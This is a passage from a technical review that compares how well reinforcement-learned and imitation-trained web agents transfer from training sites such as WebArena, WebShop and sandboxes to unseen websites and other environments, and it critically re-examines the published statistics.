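Other experiments also found that weighting matters, but the better kind varied. Zhang and colleagues compared weighting by length with equal weighting in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and WebShop, an imitation shopping site. In their main runs, equal weighting alone raised success in ALFWorld by about 3 points for each of two models, but lowered the smaller model's success on WebShop from 65.6% to 52.3%. Each figure comes from one training seed.

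In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained web agents on tasks from WebGym, which covers about 128,000 real websites. Failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps at the start and successful ones 5.1, so when every attempt had equal weight, each action in a failure counted less. This weighting seems to have caused the agent to take more steps and fill its notes with generic headings such as "current_step". Only 7% of attempts kept the same headings from the first step to the last. When the team let an attempt's weight grow with its length, that share rose to 65% and attempts became shorter, while success on held-out websites hardly changed.

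When an agent trained on this many websites develops a bad habit, a shortage of websites is unlikely to be the cause. A bad habit in an agent trained on WebArena is therefore weak evidence that WebArena's five sites are too few. The verifier or the update rule could have caused it, and in that case adding sites would not remove it.

The published web agents also differ in their verifiers and in how they weight attempts. Wei and colleagues divide each attempt's loss by its number of actions, so long successes do not gain extra weight as they did in the phone experiment. Their rewards still come from WebArena's verifiers, which make the errors that the experts found. To measure the effect of the number of sites, an experimenter would have to keep the verifier's standards and the weighting the same while changing that number.

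## Tests on websites left out of training

Testing a policy on a website it was not trained on shows how much of what it learned works elsewhere. Behavior learned through imitation may transfer differently from behavior learned through reinforcement learning, so the results for each should be reported separately.

### Reinforcement learning: from WebShop to WebFactory

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the earliest tests of this kind. The researchers built a simulated shop with 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon, trained agents in it, and tested them on amazon.com and ebay.com. Each instruction asks for a product with certain attributes, options such as size or colour, and a maximum price. The reward is the share of these requirements that the purchase meets, reduced if the product is the wrong type.

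Two models first learned by imitating people, one to write search queries and the other to choose what to click. Only the second model was then trained with reinforcement learning. On 500 new instructions in the same shop, this training raised the average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the share of instructions met in full went from 29.1% to 28.7%. The average attempt shrank from 9.4 pages to 4.8, and the agent became worse at selecting the requested options.

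*WebShop* describes the transfer to the two live sites as "non-trivial" in its abstract. The agents did better on Amazon than on eBay, as expected, since the products in the original shop came from Amazon. Neither site tested whether the agents could navigate an unfamiliar interface, because a translator converted each site's HTML into the simplified format used in the original shop, where the only two kinds of action are searching and choosing. Reinforcement learning barely changed the success rate in the original shop, so most of the ability that carried over probably came from imitation and pretraining.

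Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, set a harder test. Their agent sees a screenshot of the real page with a number on every link, button and text box. It trains in a loop:

1. A language model proposes tasks for a website, based on the site's name or some screenshots.
2. The agent attempts each task in at most ten steps and writes out its reasoning before every action.
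3. Another model looks at the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, then gives a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The agent learns to imitate its own successful attempts, including the reasoning.

The last step is called filtered behaviour cloning, and it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big],$$

where R(τ) is the reward of attempt τ, and a_t and h_t are the action and history at step t. Failed attempts have R = 0 and drop out. This is reinforcement learning in a simple form, because the policy learns from rewards on its own attempts, but it has no term that makes the actions in failed attempts less likely.

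The training sites came from WebArena and from WebVoyager's live websites. The test on unseen websites used 500 tasks on 85 other live sites. Training raised the success rate there by 7.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 5.3 points for a 34-billion-parameter one. Zhou, Yang and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 30% on unseen tasks and websites. With 500 tasks, the standard error of a difference is at most about 3.2 points, so the 7.2-point gain is fairly secure and the 5.3-point gain less so. Reinforcement learning on a limited set of sites can improve an agent on sites it has never seen, but this is not quite a test of sandbox training because some of the training sites were live.

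In *WebFactory*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, only on sandboxes. Language models wrote the code for these ten offline websites: a shop, food delivery, hotels, flights, job listings, car rental, event tickets, short-term rentals, email and company records. The researchers then tested the model on 30 tasks each on Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.

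| Test site | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 22.3% | 55.7% | +33.4 |
| Airbnb | 18.7% | 51.2% | +32.5 |
| Booking | 20.1% | 53.3% | +33.2 |

The average rose from 20.4% to 53.4%. Fan and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 13.0–30.0% and 43.0–63.5% for the 90 tasks, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance. (One task in 30 is worth 3.3 points, and most of the scores in the table aren't multiples of that, so they must average several runs or include partial credit.)

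The training method differs from the online reinforcement learning of WebRL and WebAgent-R1. A stronger model, OpenAI's computer-use-preview, first recorded attempts at the tasks. The student then proposed five responses at each recorded step, and each response earned

$$R_t = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

A click earns an accuracy reward of 1 if it lands on the element that the stronger model clicked, and 0 otherwise. If the recorded action adds headphones to the cart from the results page, a student that opens the product's page first earns only the 0.2 for correct formatting, even though it could still buy them. This reward is as narrow as the one-path reward that hurt the phone agents of Wang and colleagues. The student also never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. The result shows that reward-based training on ten sandboxes can carry over to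 live sites, but this training has a lot in common with imitation.

The test sites also closely resembled the training sites. Fan and colleagues chose Amazon to match their shop, Airbnb to match their short-term rental site and Booking to match their hotel site. A habit such as looking for price filters in a sidebar could have helped on both sites in a pair, even if it would be useless on a forum.

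Comparison with GUI-R1-3B helps separate overfitting from the difficulty of the live sites, because that agent learned from human-annotated data and did not train on the ten sandboxes.

| Agent | Operations on the ten sites | Questions on the ten sites | Live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 18.3% | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 68.2% | 64.6% | 37.0% |
| WebFactory-3B | 71.8% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

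WebFactory's agent does not appear to have mainly memorised its ten training sites. It led GUI-R1, which had not practised on the sandboxes or the live sites, by only about 3 points on the sandboxes but by 16 points on the live sites. Memorisation would have produced a larger lead on the sandboxes. WebFactory's agent did gain about 20 points more on the sandboxes than on the live sites, but the same difference for GUI-R1 was about 33 points, so the live tasks were evidently harder to improve on.

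### Supervised fine-tuning on WebArena or live sites

The most detailed comparison of training sites comes from imitation learning. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collected demonstrations by letting a language model explore a site without first giving it a task. After every four actions, another model tried to write an instruction describing what the explorer had achieved so far. If it found no sensible description, the exploration stopped. Otherwise, the instruction and the actions became a demonstration.

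The team gathered 4,695 demonstrations on WebArena's sites and 5,577 on the 15 live sites of WebVoyager. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each set and on the two combined, then tested the resulting models on all 812 WebArena tasks and on 557 tasks from 13 of the live sites.

| Source of demonstrations | WebArena | Live sites |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| WebArena | 16.3% | 28.1% |
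| Live sites | 9.5% | 35.2% |
| Both | 14.9% | 34.1% |

Demonstrations from WebArena alone raised success on live sites by 23.7 points over the base model, about 77% of the gain from live-site demonstrations. Murty and colleagues describe this transfer as poor because the WebArena model scored 7.1 points below the live-site model, but it looks much better relative to the base model. On WebArena, live-site demonstrations raised success by 8.5 points, compared with 15.3 points for WebArena demonstrations.

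Each model beat the other by about 7 points on the group of sites where it had trained. Because the advantage appears in both directions, neither an easier test nor a better overall model can explain it. But the base model solved almost nothing, so much of the gain that the two trained models share may come from skills as basic as writing actions in the correct format.

The results by site are as follows.

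| Test site | Trained on live sites | Trained on WebArena | Trained on both | Effect of own group's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WebArena** | | | | |
| Forum | 9.6% | 26.3% | 25.4% | +15.8 |
| GitLab | 5.6% | 18.4% | 16.8% | +11.2 |
| Map | 14.8% | 15.6% | 10.9% | −3.9 |
| Content management | 5.5% | 11.5% | 9.9% | +4.4 |
| Shop | 9.9% | 13.0% | 13.0% | +3.1 |
| **Live** | | | | |
| Allrecipes | 37.8% | 26.7% | 29.5% | +2.8 |
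| Amazon | 43.9% | 24.4% | 34.1% | +9.7 |
| Apple | 27.9% | 32.6% | 34.9% | +2.3 |
| ArXiv | 46.5% | 27.9% | 44.2% | +16.3 |
| BBC News | 42.9% | 33.3% | 28.6% | −4.7 |
| Cambridge Dictionary | 58.1% | 46.5% | 48.8% | +2.3 |
| Coursera | 45.2% | 47.6% | 42.9% | −4.7 |
| ESPN | 22.7% | 20.5% | 27.3% | +6.8 |
| GitHub | 17.1% | 12.2% | 19.5% | +7.3 |
| Google Maps | 46.3% | 34.1% | 43.9% | +9.8 |
| Google Search | 2.7% | 0.0% | 6.2% | +6.2 |
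| Hugging Face | 18.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 0.0 |
| Wolfram Alpha | 43.5% | 26.1% | 45.7% | +19.6 |

Murty and colleagues report that adding data from the test site's own group helped on 13 of the 18 sites. They compare a model trained on both groups with one trained only on the other group, and the last column gives the difference in points. Their table shows an improvement on 14 sites, because four of the five WebArena sites improved and they count only three in the text. The model trained on both groups also had about twice as much data, but quantity alone does not explain the pattern, because adding data from the other group helped on only 6 of the 18 sites.

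The live sites have about 43 tasks each, so one task changes a site's score by more than 2 points, and most differences on individual sites could be due to chance. The gaps on WebArena's forum and GitLab are more reliable, at more than three standard errors. Both gaps may reflect missing skills more than unfamiliar layouts. Murty and colleagues did not allow their explorer to log in or submit content on live sites, so the live-site model had no demonstrations of posting to a forum or editing a repository there.

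The model trained on WebArena solved 15.6% of WebArena's map tasks, but adding demonstrations from live websites to its training lowered this to 10.9%. Murty and colleagues suggest that Google Maps is the cause. Google Maps searches by meaning, so a loose request such as "somewhere to eat near the stadium" can bring up suitable places. WebArena's map doesn't, so the agent has to work out a more exact query. An agent that learned to search on Google Maps could therefore type requests that don't work on WebArena's map.

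This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages are consistent with 20 and 14 successes out of 128 tasks, a difference of about one standard error. The model trained only on live sites solved 19 of the tasks, although if the explanation were right, loose searching should have lowered its score the most.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) found stronger transfer with a more capable model. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 3,000 tasks for six WebArena applications, including Wikipedia, and to attempt them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 2,322 successful trajectories selected by a judge. They tested it mainly on WorkArena, a set of tasks on ServiceNow, which companies use for jobs such as filing records and ordering equipment. ServiceNow's layouts, forms and navigation differ from those of the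 WebArena applications.

The model's success rate rose from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena, whose sites supplied its demonstrations. On WorkArena, a platform left out of its training, the rate rose from 33.3% to 51.5% on the simpler level and from 2.2% to 9.7% on a harder level with longer tasks. The gain on the simpler level was larger, in percentage points, than the gain on WebArena. Lù and Reddy suggest that six applications are enough to cover the basic skills of using a website, such as filling in forms, searching and reading tables.

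The kinds of task on which performance improved make this claim less general. The counts below are calculated from the percentages for the simpler level. The last column gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same trajectories.

| Kind of task | Tasks | 9B: before → after | 4B: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order an item | 90 | 52 → 87 | 41 → 83 |
| Create a record | 50 | 16 → 23 | 19 → 20 |
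| Read a chart | 40 | 17 → 26 | 24 → 23 |
| Navigate | 30 | 16 → 21 | 19 → 15 |
| Sort a list | 60 | 8 → 12 | 7 → 7 |
| Filter a list | 60 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| All | 330 | 110 → 170 | 111 → 148 |

Ordering accounts for 35 of the larger model's 60 additional successes. It has an obvious counterpart in WebArena's shop, where the demonstrations include managing a cart. On the other 240 tasks, the larger model still improved by 10.4 points, almost exactly its gain on WebArena. The smaller model solved five fewer of these tasks after training. Its entire gain came from ordering, so the average on a new platform can rise even when only one skill carries over.

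Lù and Reddy also tested on VisualWebArena, whose tasks require understanding images. They class the whole benchmark as outside the training distribution, but it includes a shop and a forum as well as a classified advertisements site. Success rose from 22.4% to 35.8% on the classifieds, by 2.6 points on the shop and by 14.1 points on the forum. The scores before and after training apparently cover different tasks, because the base model's percentages fit the benchmark's 449-task test split and the trained model's do not. This weakens what would otherwise be good evidence of transfer.

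These gains came from imitating a teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, that already worked well on many sites. It solves 79.7% of the simpler WorkArena tasks, so the student had good general behaviour to copy. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on WebArena has no such teacher and must learn from its own attempts.

Training on demonstrations, even a large number of them, does not always improve an agent on websites left out of training. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 52,000 steps from AgentTrek, a collection of trajectories based on web tutorials. On the simpler WorkArena tasks, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 12.1%, but Gemma3-4B barely changed (3.6% to 3.3%) and Qwen3-8B fell from 35.2% to 33.3%. Qwen3-8B started out the strongest, so it had less to gain from learning the basics. Copying another model's style of reasoning may also have hurt it, since its results improved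 when the team replaced the original reasoning with text it had written itself.

### Why scores on different sites are hard to compare

Some live websites block automated visitors, and others change until a task is no longer possible, which is why Murty and colleagues left out Google Flights and Booking. Fan and colleagues had people check every live task within 24 hours before the test, which rules out missing products and broken pages. But a person may pass a bot check that stops an agent. The ten training sites had no bot checks and started with the user logged in.

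The judges differ too. In *NNetNav*, WebArena's own checks score the sandbox tasks, while GPT-4V, a model that reads images, scores the live ones from screenshots. Comparing the agent with its base model removes some of this problem, but not all of it. Let b be the share of attempts that a site blocks, s the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. If these rates stay the same during training, and p is the success rate on an unblocked site, then

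$$\text{measured gain} = (1-b)(s-f)\,(p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises an agent's true success rate on unblocked runs by 20 points on every site. On a sandbox that blocks no runs, with a verifier that accepts 80% of successes and 5% of failures, the measured gain is 15 points. On a live site that blocks 25% of runs, which count as failures, and whose verifier accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, the measured gain is 10.5 points. The agent would seem to have overfitted to the sandbox even though it improved equally on both. If the sandbox verifier were stricter and the live site blocked no runs, the error would go the other way and hide real overfitting.

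Familiarity from pretraining is harder to correct for. Zhou, Yang and colleagues found that a language model could propose suitable practice tasks for a popular website such as Amazon from its name alone, but needed more context, such as screenshots, for WebArena's self-hosted sites. Amazon is therefore not entirely new to such a model, even if no training task came from there. Comparing against the base model's score corrects only for the knowledge that model can already use. Suppose it has learned where Amazon's filters are but writes malformed clicks. Training in any sandbox could fix the clicks and let the model use that knowledge, which would raise its score more on Amazon than on an obscure shop. Newly built sites, or copies of real ones with different structures and names, would make a better test.

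### Leaving out one WebArena site

A more direct test would use only WebArena. The experimenter would train one policy by reinforcement learning on four of the five sites and another on all five, then test both policies and the model they started from on the fifth site. The experimenter would repeat this with each site left out in turn. The tasks, verifiers and allowed actions would be the same for all three models, so the comparison would not require two sites of equal difficulty.

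For a left-out site j, the share of the possible gain that carries over is

$$T_j = \frac{S_j(\theta_{-j}) - S_j(\theta_0)}{S_j(\theta_{\text{all}}) - S_j(\theta_0)}.$$

S_j is the success rate on new tasks from site j, θ₀ the weights before reinforcement learning, θ₋ⱼ the weights after practice on the other four sites, and θ_all the weights after practice on all five. If the starting model solves 20% of the forum tasks, the four-site policy 41% and the five-site policy 50%, then T is (41 − 20)/(50 − 20), or 70%. Most of the gain would come from skills learned on the other sites, and the remaining 9 points would come from practising on the forum itself. Those points could reflect useful knowledge of the forum as well as memorised routes.

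WebArena-Lite's demonstrations cover all five sites, so both policies should start from a model that imitated only demonstrations from the four sites they share. Wei and colleagues' prompt would also have to change when the content-management system is left out, because its examples include a click on that site's reports menu. If both policies make the same total number of attempts, the four-site policy gets 25% more practice on each of its sites, whereas equal practice per site gives the five-site policy more attempts overall. Running the comparison both ways would show whether this difference in practice affects the result.

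WebRL and WebAgent-R1 trained on all five sites together, so their published scores cannot be used for this comparison. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues observe that recent studies mostly train on some tasks from a benchmark and test on others from the same environment. *NNetNav* comes closer by leaving out whole groups of sites, but it uses supervised fine-tuning and never leaves out a single WebArena site.

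The main obstacles are the number of training runs and the small number of test tasks. Training two policies for each of the five left-out sites takes ten runs, or thirty with three random seeds. WebArena-Lite has about 33 test tasks per site, so at success rates near 40%, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The 381-task test split that Lù and Reddy use would reduce this to about 8 points.

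Five sites provide only five comparisons, however many tasks each site has. Even if the four-site policy did worse on all five, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.0625. The comparisons are also not independent, because any two of the four-site training sets share three sites. The shop and the content-management system both run on Magento, so when one is left out, the policy still trains on a site that uses the same software.

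Leaving out any of the other sites removes a whole category. A policy tested on the forum would have practised on no other forum, which is a harder test than moving from one forum to another. Adding a second forum, shop and code-hosting site built on different software would let researchers measure both kinds of transfer with the same verifiers. If a policy practises on one shop and fails on another, it has probably learned habits specific to the first. A policy that fails on the first forum it encounters may never have learned how forums work.

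## Training in one environment and testing in another

An agent that moves from a shopping site to a forum faces new layouts and tasks, but it still reads and clicks on pages. Several groups have tested much larger changes of environment, such as from a simulated shop to a household text game. They apply online reinforcement learning in one environment and measure how performance changes in others, while keeping the model, the algorithm and usually the tests constant. Most of their environments are not websites, but all of the groups include WebShop, a simulated shop in which an agent can only search and choose.

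### Transfer to and from WebShop

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by group relative policy optimisation. They trained each model in a single environment and then tested it in all five:

- WebShop
- SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine
- TextCraft, a text game about crafting items in Minecraft
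- ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks
- BabyAI, a grid world where the agent has to reach, pick up or open things

The score for a test task is the average of eight attempts. WebShop and BabyAI give graded rewards, so their scores are not pure success rates.

The team first looked at transfer within each environment. They split the tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them, and trained separate models on each half. The table shows how these models scored on the hard test tasks. The last column is the gain from training on easy tasks as a share of the gain from training on hard ones.

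| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |

Easy tasks were therefore almost as useful as hard ones in three of the environments. Like the tests on WebArena-Lite, this one cannot distinguish general skill from knowledge of the environment.

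Transfer to other environments was much weaker. Averaged over the five training environments, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 50.7 points where it had trained and 3.3 points elsewhere. The larger model gained 41.5 points where it had trained and 3.4 elsewhere. The next table gives the scores before and after training for every pair that includes WebShop.

| Other environment | Trained on WebShop, tested there (3B) | Same (7B) | Trained there, tested on WebShop (3B) | Same (7B) |
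|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 23.7 → 25.8 | 31.2 → 33.3 | 15.3 → 23.0 | 28.6 → 47.1 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 → 18.5 | 33.6 → 40.8 | 15.3 → 14.5 | 28.6 → 38.3 |
| ALFWorld | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 | 15.3 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 |
| BabyAI | 61.8 → 70.9 | 67.0 → 79.2 | 15.3 → 28.4 | 28.6 → 10.3 |

Training on WebShop raised the WebShop scores to 87.9 and 86.5. WebShop has 200 test tasks, so each score has a standard error of at most about 3.5 points. The larger model's 18-point changes after training on SearchQA and BabyAI are well beyond that, but some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

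The gain from training on SearchQA may come from learning how to phrase a search, which is useful on any website with a search box. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping instruction into the search box and gets irrelevant products, while the model trained on SearchQA searches for the key details and picks the right item. The benefit was not equal in both directions, as the larger model gained only 2 points on SearchQA from training on WebShop.

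The larger model also improved on BabyAI, a grid world where it is less obvious why shopping practice should help. Its gain was 56% of the gain from training on BabyAI itself. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easy to transfer to because they need little background knowledge. They found transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA harder, which they attribute to sparse feedback and strict rules about actions. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, so an agent with the wrong habits gets no hint about how to correct them.

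They also had GPT-5-mini classify the failed attempts. Forgetting or contradicting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of WebShop failures among agents trained on WebShop and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. Both groups had been through reinforcement learning, so this does not show that training elsewhere made agents more forgetful, since they may have been that forgetful before training.

A later version of the study, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, describes transfer to unseen environments as "unstable", where the first version used "weaker". "Unstable" fits the results better because the average gain of 3 or 4 points combines some large gains with some large losses.

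### Forgetting after a second environment

A policy that overfits to its latest environment might lose what it learned in an earlier one. Xi and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment until it stopped improving and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The score in the first environment fell by an average of only 2.0 points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. The WebShop score fell by at most 1.4 points.

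Training in one environment first did not help much in the second. In Xi and colleagues' figures, sequential training scored higher than ordinary training in the second environment in only 5 of the 20 pairs and was 2.3 points lower on average, although they write that it matches or exceeds ordinary training there. WebShop scores were lower in all four cases where another environment came first.

Little forgetting is encouraging for adding websites to an agent's training one at a time, but it is not evidence of general skill. The five environments look so different that a policy can easily distinguish them and could learn separate behaviour for each. A web agent could likewise recognise WebArena's shop and repeat the routes it had memorised there.

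### The BabyAI case

After training on BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's interface, which gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, such as "turn left" or "go to red ball 1". None of the other four environments does this. They think the agent comes to depend on the list, gets worse at planning ahead and fails to produce valid actions without it.

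If this explanation is right, a web agent could come to depend on some convenience of its sandbox in the same way. But in the paper's own table, the smaller model trained on the same BabyAI tasks with the same list, and its WebShop score almost doubled, from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list alone is not enough to cause the damage.

In the sequential runs, BabyAI training also lowered the WebShop scores of models that had first trained on TextCraft (from 38.3 to 23.0) or ALFWorld (from 34.3 to 25.7), but a model that had first trained on WebShop lost almost nothing. BabyAI training seems to have disrupted shopping ability far more in models that had not yet trained on it. The damage was easy to repair, since the damaged model reached 83.6 when it went on to train on WebShop.

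A student course report tested the explanation. The students trained the 3-billion-parameter model on BabyAI twice, once with the list at every step and once with only a fixed set of examples of the action format. Both versions improved on BabyAI by about 5 points, and both solved 1.3% of a sample of ALFWorld games, the same share as the untrained model. Withholding the list at test time did not remove the gain on BabyAI, and adding a similar list to ALFWorld did not help. The students concluded that the training distribution matters more than the interface. BabyAI rewards an agent for going straight to an object it can see, while ALFWorld tasks require it to search several places and complete steps in the right order. In one attempt, their agent needed an apple, found none in the fridge, picked up a potato and got stuck trying to use it.

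This is a sensible account of the behaviour, but the test was weak. The sample had only 80 ALFWorld games, so 1.3% is a single game, and a model that starts with that score has almost no room to get worse. The students did not test on WebShop, where the large loss had occurred, and they used a model size that had not shown that loss. They reached their conclusion about the training distribution by ruling out other explanations, without training on a different distribution.

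### Richness and planning complexity

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked which properties of a training environment protect an agent's abilities in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target). They ran each experiment with three seeds.

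The untrained model solved almost no WebShop or SciWorld tasks, so any loss there would have been invisible. The team therefore prepared two starting models. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The second was trained by supervised fine-tuning on a mix of expert SciWorld demonstrations and the first model's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop tasks. This table gives the second model's success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

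| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

In the study by Liu and colleagues, success fell in all 12 cases where the test environment differed from the training environment, whereas it rose in most of the corresponding cases in the study by Xi and colleagues. The starting models may explain the difference. Xi and colleagues began with untrained models, which could still learn basics that help in every environment, such as how to phrase an action or take one step at a time. Liu and colleagues began with models that had already practised, so the models had fewer basics left to learn and more to forget. For WebShop in particular, Liu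 and colleagues were measuring how well a model keeps a recently acquired skill. The two studies also used different families of models, which could also matter.

Liu and colleagues explain the differences between training environments by two properties. State information richness is the amount of information the agent has to process at each step. They measured it as the average number of characters in an observation, on the grounds that all four environments describe things about equally concisely. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions. As a proxy, they let the second starting model make 128 attempts in each environment and calculated the average length

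$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = \begin{cases}\text{number of steps} & \text{if attempt } i \text{ succeeds}\\ 50 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

This measure combines the length of a solution with the model's chance of finding one. A puzzle that the model nearly always fails gets a value close to 50 even if three pushes would solve it.

To compare transfer, the trained models were ranked in each environment outside their training, and each model's ranks were added up. A lower total means that a model kept more of its abilities.

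| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average length | Gain in training | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 points | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 points | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 points | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 points | 8 |

Liu and colleagues describe both properties as highly correlated with transfer, but the rank correlations calculated from this table are only 0.4 for richness and 0.6 for planning complexity. With four environments, even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in twelve. Transfer is more strongly correlated with a simpler quantity, the model's gain in its training environment. Models that gained less there tended to lose less elsewhere, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

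The team checked this rival explanation by training longer on Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6. The Sokoban model still solved more WebShop tasks than the ALFWorld model (36.9% against 30.5%) and about as many SciWorld tasks (9.7% against 10.0%). The size of the training gain therefore does not fully explain how well a model does in other environments. Realism does not seem to matter much either, since training on an abstract puzzle hurt the model's performance on laboratory tasks less than training in a simulated household did.

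### Adding irrelevant details

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence for richness because their experiment changes it. They inserted irrelevant text into the observations during training and left the tasks, actions and rewards alone. The additions included extra objects, such as a rusty fork, in ALFWorld; invented advertisements and unsuitable products in WebShop; and details such as a leaking pipe beyond the wall in Sokoban.

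For the second starting model, training on WebShop with this clutter led to higher success in all three other environments than training without it. Success rose from 17.0% to 25.8% on ALFWorld, from 9.0% to 11.8% on Sokoban and from 13.8% to 15.5% on SciWorld. Across both starting models and three training environments, the clutter raised 11 of the 15 scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. It had little effect on success in the training environment. Too little text made no noticeable difference, and too much made the tasks hard to learn.

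The clutter mostly reduced losses in performance. It raised only one score, the 25.8% on ALFWorld, above the starting model's level. The benefit is also smaller than some of the printed figures. For the first starting model, Liu and colleagues report relative improvements of 33%, 36% and 43%, but applying their formula to the success rates in the same table gives 20%, 22% and 30%. For the second model, the printed figures match the formula.

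The added text was both irrelevant and random, so the agent may have benefited either from having more to read or from never seeing exactly the same observation twice, which makes a memorised response less reliable. Adding the same paragraph at every step would help separate these explanations, because it would make the observations longer without making them more varied. Under either explanation, the result is consistent with the small losses that followed the removal of unrelated records from simulated phone apps. The method would be easy to try on WebArena, where an experimenter could add advertisements, unrelated links or extra menu entries that differ between attempts.

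### Warm-up and written reasoning

Comparing the two starting models also shows how a supervised warm-up affects later forgetting. The second model's warm-up demonstrations covered SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop but not Sokoban.

| Reinforcement learning in | Tested in | In the warm-up? | Change without warm-up | Change with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
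| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |

The warm-up protected abilities in the environments it covered but left Sokoban, the only environment it excluded, more vulnerable. It protected WebShop even though only one in 23 warm-up examples came from there and those examples had not been filtered for success. Liu and colleagues conclude that the warm-up should cover as many domains as possible if the final use is unknown. However, they compared only one warm-up mixture with none, and the evidence of harm to uncovered environments comes from Sokoban alone.

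Training on WebArena usually follows the same two stages. By analogy, the first stage would make the agent's skills harder to lose on the five sites and easier to lose on other websites. But the analogy may be weak, because websites have far more in common with each other than Sokoban has with the demonstrations. When Lù and Reddy fine-tuned models on WebArena demonstrations, the models' success on the unfamiliar WorkArena went up.

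Liu and colleagues also compared agents that reasoned step by step in writing before each action with agents that acted immediately. Reasoning did not reliably raise success in the training environment, but it helped agents keep their abilities in other environments. An agent that writes out what it sees and what it needs has to use the current observation at least partly, which could discourage memorised responses. The reasoning agents reasoned during both training and testing, so part of the benefit may come from having time to think in an unfamiliar environment. The result is a reason not to judge written reasoning in web agents by scores on the training sites alone. Wei and colleagues had only such scores when they found that longer reasoning slightly lowered their agent's final score.

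### Transfer between WebShop and WebArena

Of these experiments, only the one with DreamGym, a system Chen and colleagues built, includes WebArena. As in DynaWeb, a language model simulates the pages the agent practises on. The model produces a clean list of the elements on each page instead of raw HTML.

Chen and colleagues report that an agent trained on simulated WebShop tasks did better on WebArena than a model fine-tuned on WebArena demonstrations. Likewise, an agent trained on simulated WebArena tasks did better on WebShop than a model fine-tuned on WebShop demonstrations. Both agents' performance dropped sharply on ALFWorld, a simulated household environment. They take these results as evidence that the agents learned general behaviour that carries over between websites but not to household tasks.

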